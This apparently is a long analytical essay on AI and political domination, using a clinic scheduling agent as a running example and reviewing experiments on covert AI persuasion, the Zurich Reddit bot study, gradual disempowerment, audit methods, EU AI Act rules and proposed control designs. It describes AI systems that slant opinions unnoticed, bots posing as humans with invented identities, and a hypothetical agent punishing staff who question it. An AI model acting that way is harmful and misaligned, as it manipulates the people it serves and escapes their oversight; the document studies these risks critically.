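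But someone still has the power to write the rule. Pettit distinguishes a state's power to discriminate, by treating similar people differently, from its discretion over which laws to impose on everyone. Fixed software can greatly reduce the first kind of power without reducing the second. It may even concentrate the second, since one supplier's update can replace the judgement of a thousand receptionists. Those receptionists would have favoured different patients, so a patient who did badly at one clinic could have tried another.

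Robodebt automated income averaging and applied the same arithmetic to everyone, but the government could still ignore a tribunal's rulings.

Sparks and Jayaram anticipate some of this. In their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, the bank's officials must be under the equal influence of citizens. Customers must be able to challenge decisions, or the algorithm may "simply transmit the will of its creators". They therefore claim only that automation can reduce domination under the right conditions. Hamilton considers his argument compatible with theirs, and he seems to be right, since in both, freedom depends on whether people can hold anyone to account.

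Their argument also works better for fixed rules than for AI agents. A program that books the most urgent patient first leaves little room for discretion. An agent built on a language model may interpret "urgent" differently for two patients who describe the same pain in different words. The supplier may not have intended this, and it may be less unfair than a receptionist's favouritism, but the agent isn't applying a rule predictably. Giving an agent broad instructions such as "use your judgement" would bring back much of the discretion that automation was supposed to remove.

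### The software, the firm or nobody

If the receptionist is not free, Maas's two works suggest different answers about who dominates her. In her thesis, Maas blames the people who develop and deploy a system, while in her article she describes a relation of arbitrary power between the AI itself and the person subject to it.

The scheduling agent might qualify as a dominating agent on Pettit's definition of agency. He counts a system as an agent if it reliably achieves a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. He uses this definition to explain how a local council or a team of lifeguards can dominate people, but it seems to fit much software too. Pettit also requires a dominating agent to know that it has the power to interfere, since it could not otherwise use that power. It is unclear whether a record of its own permissions would give the scheduling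 agent this knowledge.

It is also unclear whether the agent has a will of its own. If it pursues only the goals the supplier gave it, it carries out the supplier's will. But suppose the agent starts giving worse shifts to people who question the schedule, because their questions slow it down. Nobody wanted this, and Sparks and Jayaram could call it a fault rather than domination. Yet the receptionist would soon learn to keep quiet, as she would with a vindictive manager.

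Even then, the supplier and the manager would matter more than the software. They could correct the fault, but nobody could make them. They also know they can change the agent's behaviour, and they have their own reasons for doing so. Identifying them as the dominating parties gives the receptionist someone to complain to.

Examining an AI system's influence on one person at a time can still miss how much power its supplier has. Suppose a supplier's agents help a million patients a year choose a hospital, and the supplier moves one hospital group to the top of the list. This raises each patient's chance of choosing that group from 20% to 22%. Few patients would have a serious complaint, because the change hardly affects any one choice. But the group gains 20,000 patients a year, so the supplier can decide which hospitals prosper without dominating any particular patient.

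Sometimes nobody holds the power. Suppose four clinics in a town use different AI agents, and each agent treats a patient's rejection by another clinic as a sign that the patient is unreliable. A woman misses two appointments during a bus strike. One agent removes her from its clinic's list, and the other three then refuse to register her. No clinic intended to leave her without a doctor, and none can make the others take her.

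If domination requires an agent, nobody dominates this woman, though each clinic has treated her badly. On a structural account, she can count as dominated because the arrangement leaves her defenceless. Maas distinguishes interpersonal domination, in which a person is subject to an AI system, from systemic domination, which is embedded in social and economic structures. She traces digital domination to a lack of effective rules combined with a political ideology that strongly favours innovation. If she is right, replacing one supplier with another would change little, because the new one would be just as free to do as it pleased.

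Structural accounts risk treating any bad situation as domination. A woman in a remote village with only one doctor also has few choices, but that alone doesn't put her under anyone's arbitrary power. Accounts that require an agent avoid this problem, and their supporters can still recognise that she needs help. Pettit accepts that people can complain of an injustice that has no offender, and that they should address the complaint to whoever can put things right, usually the state. The two approaches may therefore support the same law for the four clinics. It seems sensible to use structures to explain how people become vulnerable, and to keep the word "domination" for cases in which someone could take advantage of that vulnerability.

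### What secrecy adds

Domination can be open, as it was for a Roman slave who knew who his master was. Pettit holds that it can also be secret, because a person may learn only afterwards that somebody had power over her, and realise that she was not fully free at the time.

Covert dominance fits Pettit's theory much better than Kolodny's. Kolodny is more concerned with subordination, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit explains it, subordination exists only if people register the difference in power, for example because the stronger party uses its power or the weaker one submits. A receptionist who has never heard of the supplier is therefore not subordinate to it in this sense.

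Secrecy makes domination worse because people can't protect themselves from a power they don't know about. The man buying a ring could open a private window because he knew about targeted advertising. Secrecy also protects the powerful party, since nobody demands an explanation for a decision they haven't noticed. It spares people some fear, but they still have good reason to be afraid, which is the criterion in Pettit's eyeball test.

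Three kinds of secrecy can occur in the clinic, and they need different remedies.

**Hidden influence.** The receptionist opens a list of free shifts and assumes it is in date order, but the agent puts unpopular shifts at the top because people tend to choose the first acceptable one. She doesn't know that anything is influencing her. The clinic could tell her how the agent orders the list or let her sort it herself.

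**Visible influence with a hidden purpose.** The agent openly recommends a training course, and she knows she can refuse, but she doesn't know that the supplier earns a commission when staff enrol. As with the bonus for filling quiet hours, the clinic should disclose the commission as well as telling her that she is dealing with software.

The manager who has stopped changing schedules handed her authority to the agent without noticing, though the agent may never have misled anyone. Disclosure would not help much, because there is no hidden message or motive to disclose. The clinic would need to record how often she changes a schedule and whether she can explain the ones she approves.

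An unnoticed transfer of authority raises a difficulty for Pettit's theory. If the supplier also doesn't know that it now controls the clinic's schedules, then on his account it could not yet use this control to dominate anyone. The staff would become dominated on the day someone at the supplier looked at the approval figures, though nothing in the clinic would have changed. This seems odd, but the practical lesson is that the clinic should look for authority it has lost before anyone else discovers and uses it.

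### Persuasion, manipulation and domination

An AI system can influence someone without dominating them. Suppose a scheduling agent tries to get a receptionist to work on Saturday. It persuades her if it truthfully tells her that two colleagues are ill and 30 patients would lose their appointments, then leaves her to weigh this against her own plans. It manipulates her if it gets her to agree by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions, for example by asking late at night, when she is tired and tends to say yes.

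Manipulation can be open. An agent asking an employee to come in to work might send her a photograph of a disappointed child with every request, and she might recognise the trick but still feel too guilty to refuse. Disclosure therefore doesn't turn manipulation into persuasion. Withholding information isn't always manipulative either, since the agent could leave out a colleague's diagnosis to protect his privacy and still give her an honest reason to come in.

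Domination is a position that someone occupies, not an act like persuasion or manipulation. If the receptionist can refuse without penalty and can get a manipulative agent corrected, the agent may wrong her without anyone dominating her. But Pettit counts deception and manipulation as forms of interference, so a company that could manipulate her at will and with impunity, in choices that matter to her, would dominate her even if it had no control over her shifts. Experiments would have to establish how much influence such a company could really have.

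People can also lose autonomy without being dominated, or be dominated without losing autonomy. Rubel and colleagues describe someone raised in a closed religious community who could leave but has never had the chance to form values of her own. They contrast her with Russia's oligarchs, who can buy yachts and football clubs but are safe only while the government favours them. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled a large oil company, spent nearly a decade in prison after a power struggle with the government. Rubel and colleagues conclude that freedom requires both autonomy and the absence of domination.

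An agent can therefore be honest and still be part of an arrangement that dominates people. Suppose its message about Saturday is true, polite and free of tricks, but the receptionist knows that if she refuses, the manager could have the agent assign her night shifts for a month, and nobody could stop this. She may agree because of the 30 patients or to avoid the night shifts, and the manager could not tell which from the schedule.

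## How could deployed systems gain influence unnoticed, and what has been observed?

A company that could manipulate people at will would dominate them, but only experiments can show whether any AI system gives its owner that much influence. A system might gain influence unnoticed by slanting the help it gives, by arguing with people while hiding that it is an AI, or by gradually taking over decisions that nobody meant to hand over. Experiments show that slanted help can shift people's opinions, at least in the short term. The evidence of hidden persuasion outside experiments is much weaker, and the case that systems will gradually take over decisions is mostly an argument about the future.

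### Writing assistants that take sides

Suppose the clinic's receptionist types "The new rota is" and her email program suggests "working well for most of us". The phrase is polite and saves her time, so she accepts it. She has now told her colleagues that the rota is working well for most of them, and she may come to believe it.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of influence "latent persuasion". The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

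People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also seemed to change people's opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, a small effect but one that came from a few minutes of writing.

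Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Those who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely, but even people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences wrote posts that leaned toward its view.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. However, Jakesch and colleagues asked about participants' earlier opinions only after the task, and the assistant had slightly affected those answers too.

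*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Those people ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's view on a five-point scale than people who wrote without an assistant. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

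In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks before the task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views moved towards the assistant's, while the control group's did not. Most people again thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the cause. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or find the assistant's points easier to remember. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another possibility. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A writer can therefore judge every suggestion honestly and still end up with a one-sided essay. The practice manager who learns about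 her patients from an agent's summaries can get a one-sided view of them in the same way, because the agent chooses what she reads.

These assistants were probably far more biased than an ordinary product would be. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the complete sentences that the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes the research on how bias passes from models to their co-writers as mixed. It cites a study by Baumler and Daumé in which people's stories stayed stereotypical even when the model suggested single words that went against the stereotype. None of these experiments shows that a company has deliberately slanted a writing assistant, or that the changes in opinion last.

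### Slants that nobody designed

An assistant can misrepresent its users without favouring either side of an argument. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote another version from the writer's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. Other people judged both versions without knowing which was which.

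In the main study, with 1,501 writers, the AI versions made people seem more extreme by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale and more confident by 7.8. Models from three companies produced similar distortions without being asked to. Most writers said they did not want to appear more extreme, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly with minor changes, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

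A doctor who thinks a diagnosis is probable could sign a letter from the clinic's agent that makes her sound certain, because it is clear, well written and close to what she meant. The next doctor might then order fewer tests. Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, which could make the next doctor more likely to believe the overstated diagnosis. But findings about political paragraphs may not apply to medical letters, and a doctor who is legally responsible for a letter may read it more carefully than a paid participant reads a paragraph.

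The distortion was also hard to remove. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Using a program trained on readers' ratings to choose among the model's drafts did reduce it, but made writers less willing to accept the text. A company that trains its assistant on what users accept may therefore have little reason to fix the problem.

### When a warning helps

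Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion. Röttger and colleagues also found that pop-up notices about specific distortions did not change how often people edited or preferred the AI text.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no significant extra protection, and the warnings did not significantly lower people's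 general trust in generative AI.

Pooled across both experiments, the warning reduced the shift by about two points on a 100-point scale. This is a large share of the original shift because that shift was modest. People who have just read a warning about persuasion may also be reluctant to admit that a chatbot has persuaded them. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

The two sets of results may be compatible. A warning gives people a reason to look for weak points in a chatbot's argument, but someone who accepts half a sentence from a writing assistant has no argument in front of her to examine, since the words become her own. The studies also used different models, topics and warnings, so this explanation needs a direct test. A warning may make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones, which Orchinik and Rand did not test.

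### The bots on Change My View

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers took part using AI-run accounts without telling the forum's nearly four million members.

According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a program discarded posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model picked the best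 in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content.

The personalised replies received deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. According to the summary, no forum user raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

The researchers drew a much stronger conclusion from this than it supports. They randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but not to AI versus human replies, so the comparison with people wasn't a proper experiment. The human average includes comments that people wrote in a minute, while each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts to reply to a post the program had already selected as suitable.

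They also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts because someone had deleted them, which left 478. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI replies earned deltas on roughly 15% of those. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts would have earned one, the rate across all 1,061 falls to under 7%, which is still above the human rate. But nobody knows how deletion affected the human figure, or whether posters whose minds had not changed were more likely to delete their posts.

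The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a similar reason for caution. It reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, although this count includes comments that the researchers' analysis may have left out. A delta also isn't a very demanding measure, because posters can award one to thank someone for a point they had not considered.

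404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots also used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This makes it difficult to tell whether people responded to the arguments or to the supposed experience behind them. The deception was also one of the experiment's ethical problems. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that critics objected to the lack of informed consent, and that the university defended its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning.

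The episode shows that a small team could run such accounts for months on a forum devoted to argument, apparently without anyone there publicly voicing suspicion. It provides little evidence of how much the accounts changed anyone's beliefs.

### AI against champion debaters

A far better set of experiments compares AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were randomly matched with a human persuader or an AI system. In most conversations, the persuader argued for a position on a British political issue. The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

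The table gives the average shift in agreement, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political:

| Persuader | Shift |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
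| AI | 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294-word messages in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

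The AI also outperformed professional canvassers in a small test of behaviour, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

These findings come from large randomized comparisons, so they are much stronger evidence than the Reddit results, but they don't show that AI systems are secretly persuading the public. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, though they did not know whether their partner was human. They received about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes on a political conversation. A covert persuader would have to find people, hold their attention and get past a platform's checks, while other people argued the opposite. Hackenburg and colleagues point out most of these obstacles.

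The effect also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but a person who talks to the same assistant every day might receive hundreds of nudges in the same direction, and nobody has yet shown whether their effects would accumulate.

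A change in attitude may not change what people do either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by many of the same researchers, found no correlation between the two across 15 combinations of models and types of conversation. Information changed attitudes the most, but it did not have the same advantage in getting people to act.

Hackenburg and colleagues also worry about the companies that supply these systems. If both sides of a campaign use the same few models, a developer could tilt the result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Both sides would know they were using AI, and voters might know too, but neither side could see the developer's decision about training.

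### Authority that nobody decided to hand over

The scheduling agent took over much of the practice manager's job without persuading her of anything. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that something similar could happen to a whole society. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and take part.
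2. AI systems become able to do more of this work, and competition pushes firms and governments to use them.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them. People lose influence even where they keep their formal rights.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that hardly need workers can use their wealth to shape laws and culture, which then restrain the companies less.
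5. Eventually people can no longer recover their influence, although nobody chose this outcome and no AI system ever seized power.

Kulveit and colleagues regard the final step as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control over its future. They stress that this would not require any single transformative advance in AI.

Oil offers a partial precedent for the third step. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and many are less accountable to them. Norway is an exception, perhaps because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. This suggests that the third step is a pressure on institutions, not an inevitable result.

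*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or a shortage of computer chips could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that their argument requires only small improvements, and that institutions may keep replacing people with existing systems during a pause in research. This reply is reasonable for office work but less convincing for the later steps, which require AI to replace nearly every kind of human contribution.

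People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and governments have broken up powerful companies before. The reply is that noticing isn't enough, because a firm that goes back to human workers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fear falling behind its rivals. By the time most voters object, strikes and tax revolts may no longer give them leverage. But this reply applies mainly to the later stages. In the early stages, people still have most of their power, so anyone making the argument needs to explain why people would fail to use it for years. Covert dominance would be one explanation, since people wouldn't know they were losing power.

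Loyal AI agents could give people more influence. If everyone had an agent that understood the tax system and spotted unfair contracts, ordinary people might bargain better than they do now. However, agents that are loyal to each user can still produce a result that no user wants. An employer's agent would help the employer replace workers, and the workers' agents could do little except help them apply for the remaining jobs.

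Another objection is that power would go to the owners of AI companies, and so would remain with humans. This seems a better description of the next few years. The problem would then be the familiar one of some people dominating others, which antitrust law, taxes and elections already exist to limit. Kulveit and colleagues' argument goes beyond this only if competition eventually forces even the owners to leave decisions to machines.

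The evidence so far covers only small parts of the argument. Some organisations may be unable to stop their agents quickly, and many users of Anthropic's coding agent bypass its requests for approval, but people can mostly reverse these losses of control. Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity, so the second step has barely begun in most firms. No one has measured a society-wide loss of human influence, and it isn't clear how to do so. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection.

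### How to detect influence that people don't notice

The writing experiments show that asking people whether a system has influenced them is unreliable, so an auditor has to compare what people do under different conditions.

Auditors can use **matched users** to check whether a system treats people differently. They send pairs of requests that are identical except for one detail. Suppose 500 test patients mention private insurance and 500 matching ones don't, and a clinic's scheduling agent recommends an expensive check-up to 90 (18%) of the first group and 60 (12%) of the second. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such tests, so the clinic would have good reason to ask the supplier for an explanation.

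Such pairs can't reveal a slant that affects everyone equally. If the agent recommended the check-up to 90 patients in each group, the audit would find no difference, though the agent might be overselling to all of them. Suppliers could also recognise test accounts and treat them better, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to produce lower emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Auditors would get more reliable results by including records that real patients had volunteered.

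**Random withdrawal** can reveal a slant that affects everyone. The clinic would switch off the assistant for a randomly chosen group and compare their decisions with those of people who still had it. Jakesch and colleagues' control group did the same job in their experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, a test needs nearly 400 people in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

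The clinic doesn't have the 800 staff the test needs, but a supplier with a million users could run it in an afternoon. Such suppliers are best placed to find hidden influence, but they also have the most to lose from publishing what they find, so a regulator or large customer would probably have to insist that they publish it.

Withdrawal tests also underestimate an assistant's effect on long-term users. If it changed their opinions last year, they will still hold some of those opinions during the week without it. It is better to choose at random who receives the assistant first and to measure everyone's views beforehand, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did. Even then, a difference doesn't prove manipulation, because a good assistant ought to change some decisions. The auditor would need to check whether people endorse the changes once they know about them, and whether the changes favour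 the supplier.

Decision logs are most useful when authority passes gradually to a machine. If a log recorded only final approvals, every schedule would look like the practice manager's decision, including those she never read. A better log would record who proposed each option, what the manager changed, whether she gave a reason, and which alternatives the agent left out, since people can only judge the ideas they see.

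Suppose the log shows that she changed 40 of 200 shifts in January, 10 in June and none in December. The agent may have learned her preferences, or she may have stopped thinking about the schedule. To find out, the clinic could have her fill 20 randomly chosen shifts herself before she sees the agent's version. If her choices differ from the agent's on eight shifts, but she then approves the agent's choices and can't say why they are better, her approval no longer reflects her own judgement. Twenty shifts are too few to measure exactly how often this happens, but enough to show a problem of that size.

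None of these methods is technically difficult. A matched-user audit is the cheapest and needs no help from the supplier. Withdrawal gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect. Only a log records how a decision passed from one party to another.

### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in similarly harmful ways. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of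 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban would cover a chatbot that tricks a confused patient into giving up her savings, but it would be much harder to apply to the writing assistants. An essay writer whose view of standardised testing moves by half a point has not obviously suffered significant harm, and if the slant arose by accident in training, a regulator would struggle to call it purposeful. The same small shift in ten million people could change an election result, but each person might still suffer only slight harm. The Act does count harm to groups, so a regulator could try to argue that the shift harmed them as a group.

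Proof would also be difficult, because the regulator would have to show that people would have decided differently without the technique. A withdrawal test measures this, but Article 5 itself doesn't require companies to run one.

### What the EU makes companies disclose

The disclosure duties in Article 50 are newer and broader. Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) explains that this duty covers AI agents as well as chatbots. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Organisations must disclose any deepfakes they publish, as well as some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

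Most of these duties began on 2 August 2026. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, generative systems already on the market have until 2 December to start marking their output. The same article says the duty to make watermark detection work across systems starts on 2 February 2027. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The European Commission published guidelines on 20 July, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026).

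Article 50 would make it unlawful for a company to offer Europeans a chatbot that passes as human. That would improve honesty but give people only limited protection from hidden influence. A patient who learns that the scheduling agent is software still doesn't learn that its supplier earns a bonus for filling quiet hours. People who use a writing assistant already know that it is AI, yet it still changed their opinions in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues add that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. The warning that worked in Orchinik and Rand's study told people that a chatbot might have motives and show them only one side, which Article 50 does not require.

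The rule on text about public affairs exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption is sensible for a newspaper that uses AI to tidy a reporter's draft. But the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study reviewed their AI paragraphs and left more than three-quarters of them unchanged.

Disclosure rules also depend on someone catching those who break them. A political group that runs fake accounts won't label them, and the members of Change My View did not expose the Zurich bots in four months of arguing with them. Marks that software can detect may help platforms find some of these accounts, but an operator can use a model that doesn't add marks, or can rewrite the text to remove them.

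Neither article would help the practice manager who has stopped changing schedules, because the scheduling agent has used no manipulative technique and everyone at the clinic knows it is software. The closest rule is Article 14's duty of human oversight, but it may not apply to an agent that only books appointments and arranges shifts.

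## Which designs have been proposed to protect people, and would they work?

No EU rule clearly protects the practice manager who has stopped changing the schedules, so any protection would have to come from the design of the agents or from the clinic's own rules. Pirani and colleagues want to build it into the agents. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, in *Self-governing systems*, want the people affected to make the rules. Neither group reports a trial, so for now we can judge only the reasoning behind their designs.

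### Agents that settle for safe

Judo agents are proposed AI agents that would work between people and other AI systems to keep the whole system stable. They are named after the martial art, in which a fighter wins through balance and small movements rather than brute force. Pirani and colleagues worry that an agent that pursues one goal as far as it can may destabilize the system around it. They compare this to financial markets, where strategies that make sense for each trader can make the whole market unstable.

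A scheduling agent that maximised the number of appointments would fill every slot, so one sick doctor could disrupt the whole week's schedule. A judo agent would instead try to keep a few quantities within limits, such as a wait of no more than two days for urgent patients, no more than 45 hours of work for each nurse, and at least 5% of slots left empty. It would not search for the best possible schedule within those limits. The clinic would see slightly fewer patients in a normal week but cope better in a bad one.

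A judo agent would also assume that its knowledge is always insufficient. Pirani and colleagues take this assumption from the AI researcher Pei Wang, whose reasoning systems treat every conclusion as provisional because their knowledge, time and computing power are limited. The agent would state its confidence and margin of error, hand a decision to a person when it passed a preset threshold, and revise its beliefs when people challenged them.

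Finally, judo agents would monitor the systems around them for signs of trouble, such as shrinking spare capacity or decisions that nobody can explain. Pirani and colleagues call agents in this role "integrity sentinels". A sentinel in the clinic might detect that the share of empty slots has fallen from 5% to 1% since the supplier's last update, and that the manager has not changed a shift for months. It could warn her before anything went wrong. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, because nobody at the clinic is looking for either sign.

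### Ashby's law

Much of the design comes from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, which says that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it meets. "Variety" here means the number of distinguishable states, usually expressed as a logarithm. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula:

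V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and K is the variety that passive buffers absorb. V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcomes that matter, so a good regulator keeps it low.

In Ashby's words, quoted by the Cybernetics Society, "only variety can destroy variety". For example, suppose the clinic faces 32 kinds of disruption, each of which needs a different response, and the scheduling agent has only eight responses. The disruptions have five bits of variety (32 = 2⁵) and the responses have three (8 = 2³). However the agent uses its responses, at least two bits remain, so there are at least four different outcomes. If empty slots absorb another bit, the minimum falls to two outcomes.

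Judo agents would apply the law by adding filters and amplifiers. A filter reduces the variety that reaches people, such as when software picks 20 of 200 actions for the nurse to check. An amplifier extends the effect of a human decision, such as when the manager changes one rule that then applies to 300 bookings. With both, a few people might regulate agents that can do far more things than those people can track.

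The law also creates problems for the proposal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that only what a system will do, not what it can do, counts towards control. By this standard, a manager who could change any of 200 shifts but never changes one has no variety as a regulator. The sentinels have to satisfy the law too. If an agent can go wrong in thousands of ways, a simple sentinel won't have enough responses to contain it, and a complicated one will be hard for people to check. The clinic could avoid this dilemma by reducing what needs regulating, for instance by limiting the scheduling agent to a dozen kinds of action. That would be cheaper than a sentinel and might do more good.

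Ashby's law sets a minimum, so meeting it doesn't guarantee control. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that a regulator with good responses will still fail if it can't receive and send corrections fast enough. A nurse who reads warnings twice a day can't correct an agent that makes a booking every minute. People also tend to apply the law loosely to things they can't count. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses it to argue that a single audit can't be the only check on agents that keep choosing new courses of action, but calls this an application of the law, not a proof.

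### Holons and Markov blankets

A holon is a unit that is both a whole and part of something larger. The writer Arthur Koestler introduced the idea in the 1960s, and engineers have since used it to organise factories. The triage agent is a holon within the clinic's group of agents, that group is a holon within the clinic, and the clinic is part of a health service. In Pirani and colleagues' design, each level deals with its own problems and answers to the level above. The health service would set limits on waiting times without specifying what the clinic does when a patient is late. Designers could also leave parts of the system as rough placeholders and fill in the details only when something unexpected happens.

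Pirani and colleagues admit that such a model is hard to keep up to date as the organisation changes. Nesting also leaves out some of the most powerful parties. For example, the scheduling agent's supplier may serve thousands of clinics, so it is neither part of this clinic nor a level above it, but it can change how they all rank patients.

A Markov blanket is a statistical boundary around a variable. In a network of causes and effects, it consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Anyone who knows all their values can learn nothing more about the variable from the rest of the network.

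For example, a patient's message determines her urgency rating. The rating and the number of free slots determine her appointment date, and staff illness affects the number of free slots. The blanket of the urgency rating is the message, the date and the number of free slots. If an auditor doesn't know the rating, a late date suggests a low one, but less strongly if there were few free slots. An auditor who knows the message, the date and the number of free slots learns nothing more about the rating by finding out who was ill.

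Pirani and colleagues want groups of judo agents to form an "Agentic Markov Blanket" that filters what passes between people and other AI systems. The conference abstract *Agentic Markov Blankets for Trustworthy Governance in Hybrid Reality* (Pirani, Carbonari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a trustworthy layer between people and increasingly complex AI.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't carry over to this layer. A statistical blanket describes which variables carry information, and nobody has to enforce it. Pirani and colleagues replace this statistical property with what they call autonomy, the agents' ability to model, predict and control what crosses the boundary. Whether any agents could do this is an engineering question. A patient can bypass the boundary, for example, by telephoning the receptionist. And if the layer did control everything that staff saw of the other systems,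 it would be better placed than any other part of the clinic to dominate the staff covertly.

### When should an agent ask a person?

Pirani and colleagues want agents to defer to people past set thresholds, but they don't say what the thresholds should be. One way to choose them is to compare the expected loss from acting alone with the expected loss from asking.

Suppose a wrong urgency rating costs 100 and asking a nurse costs 5, in whatever units the clinic uses. If the agent's chance of error is *p*, acting alone costs 100*p* on average. If the nurse is always right, asking costs 5. The agent should therefore ask when

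100*p* > 5, or *p* > 5%

Nurses also make mistakes. If this one is wrong 3% of the time, asking costs 5 for her time and another 3 for her expected errors, or 8 altogether, so the threshold rises to 8%. In general:

threshold = (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error) + the person's error rate

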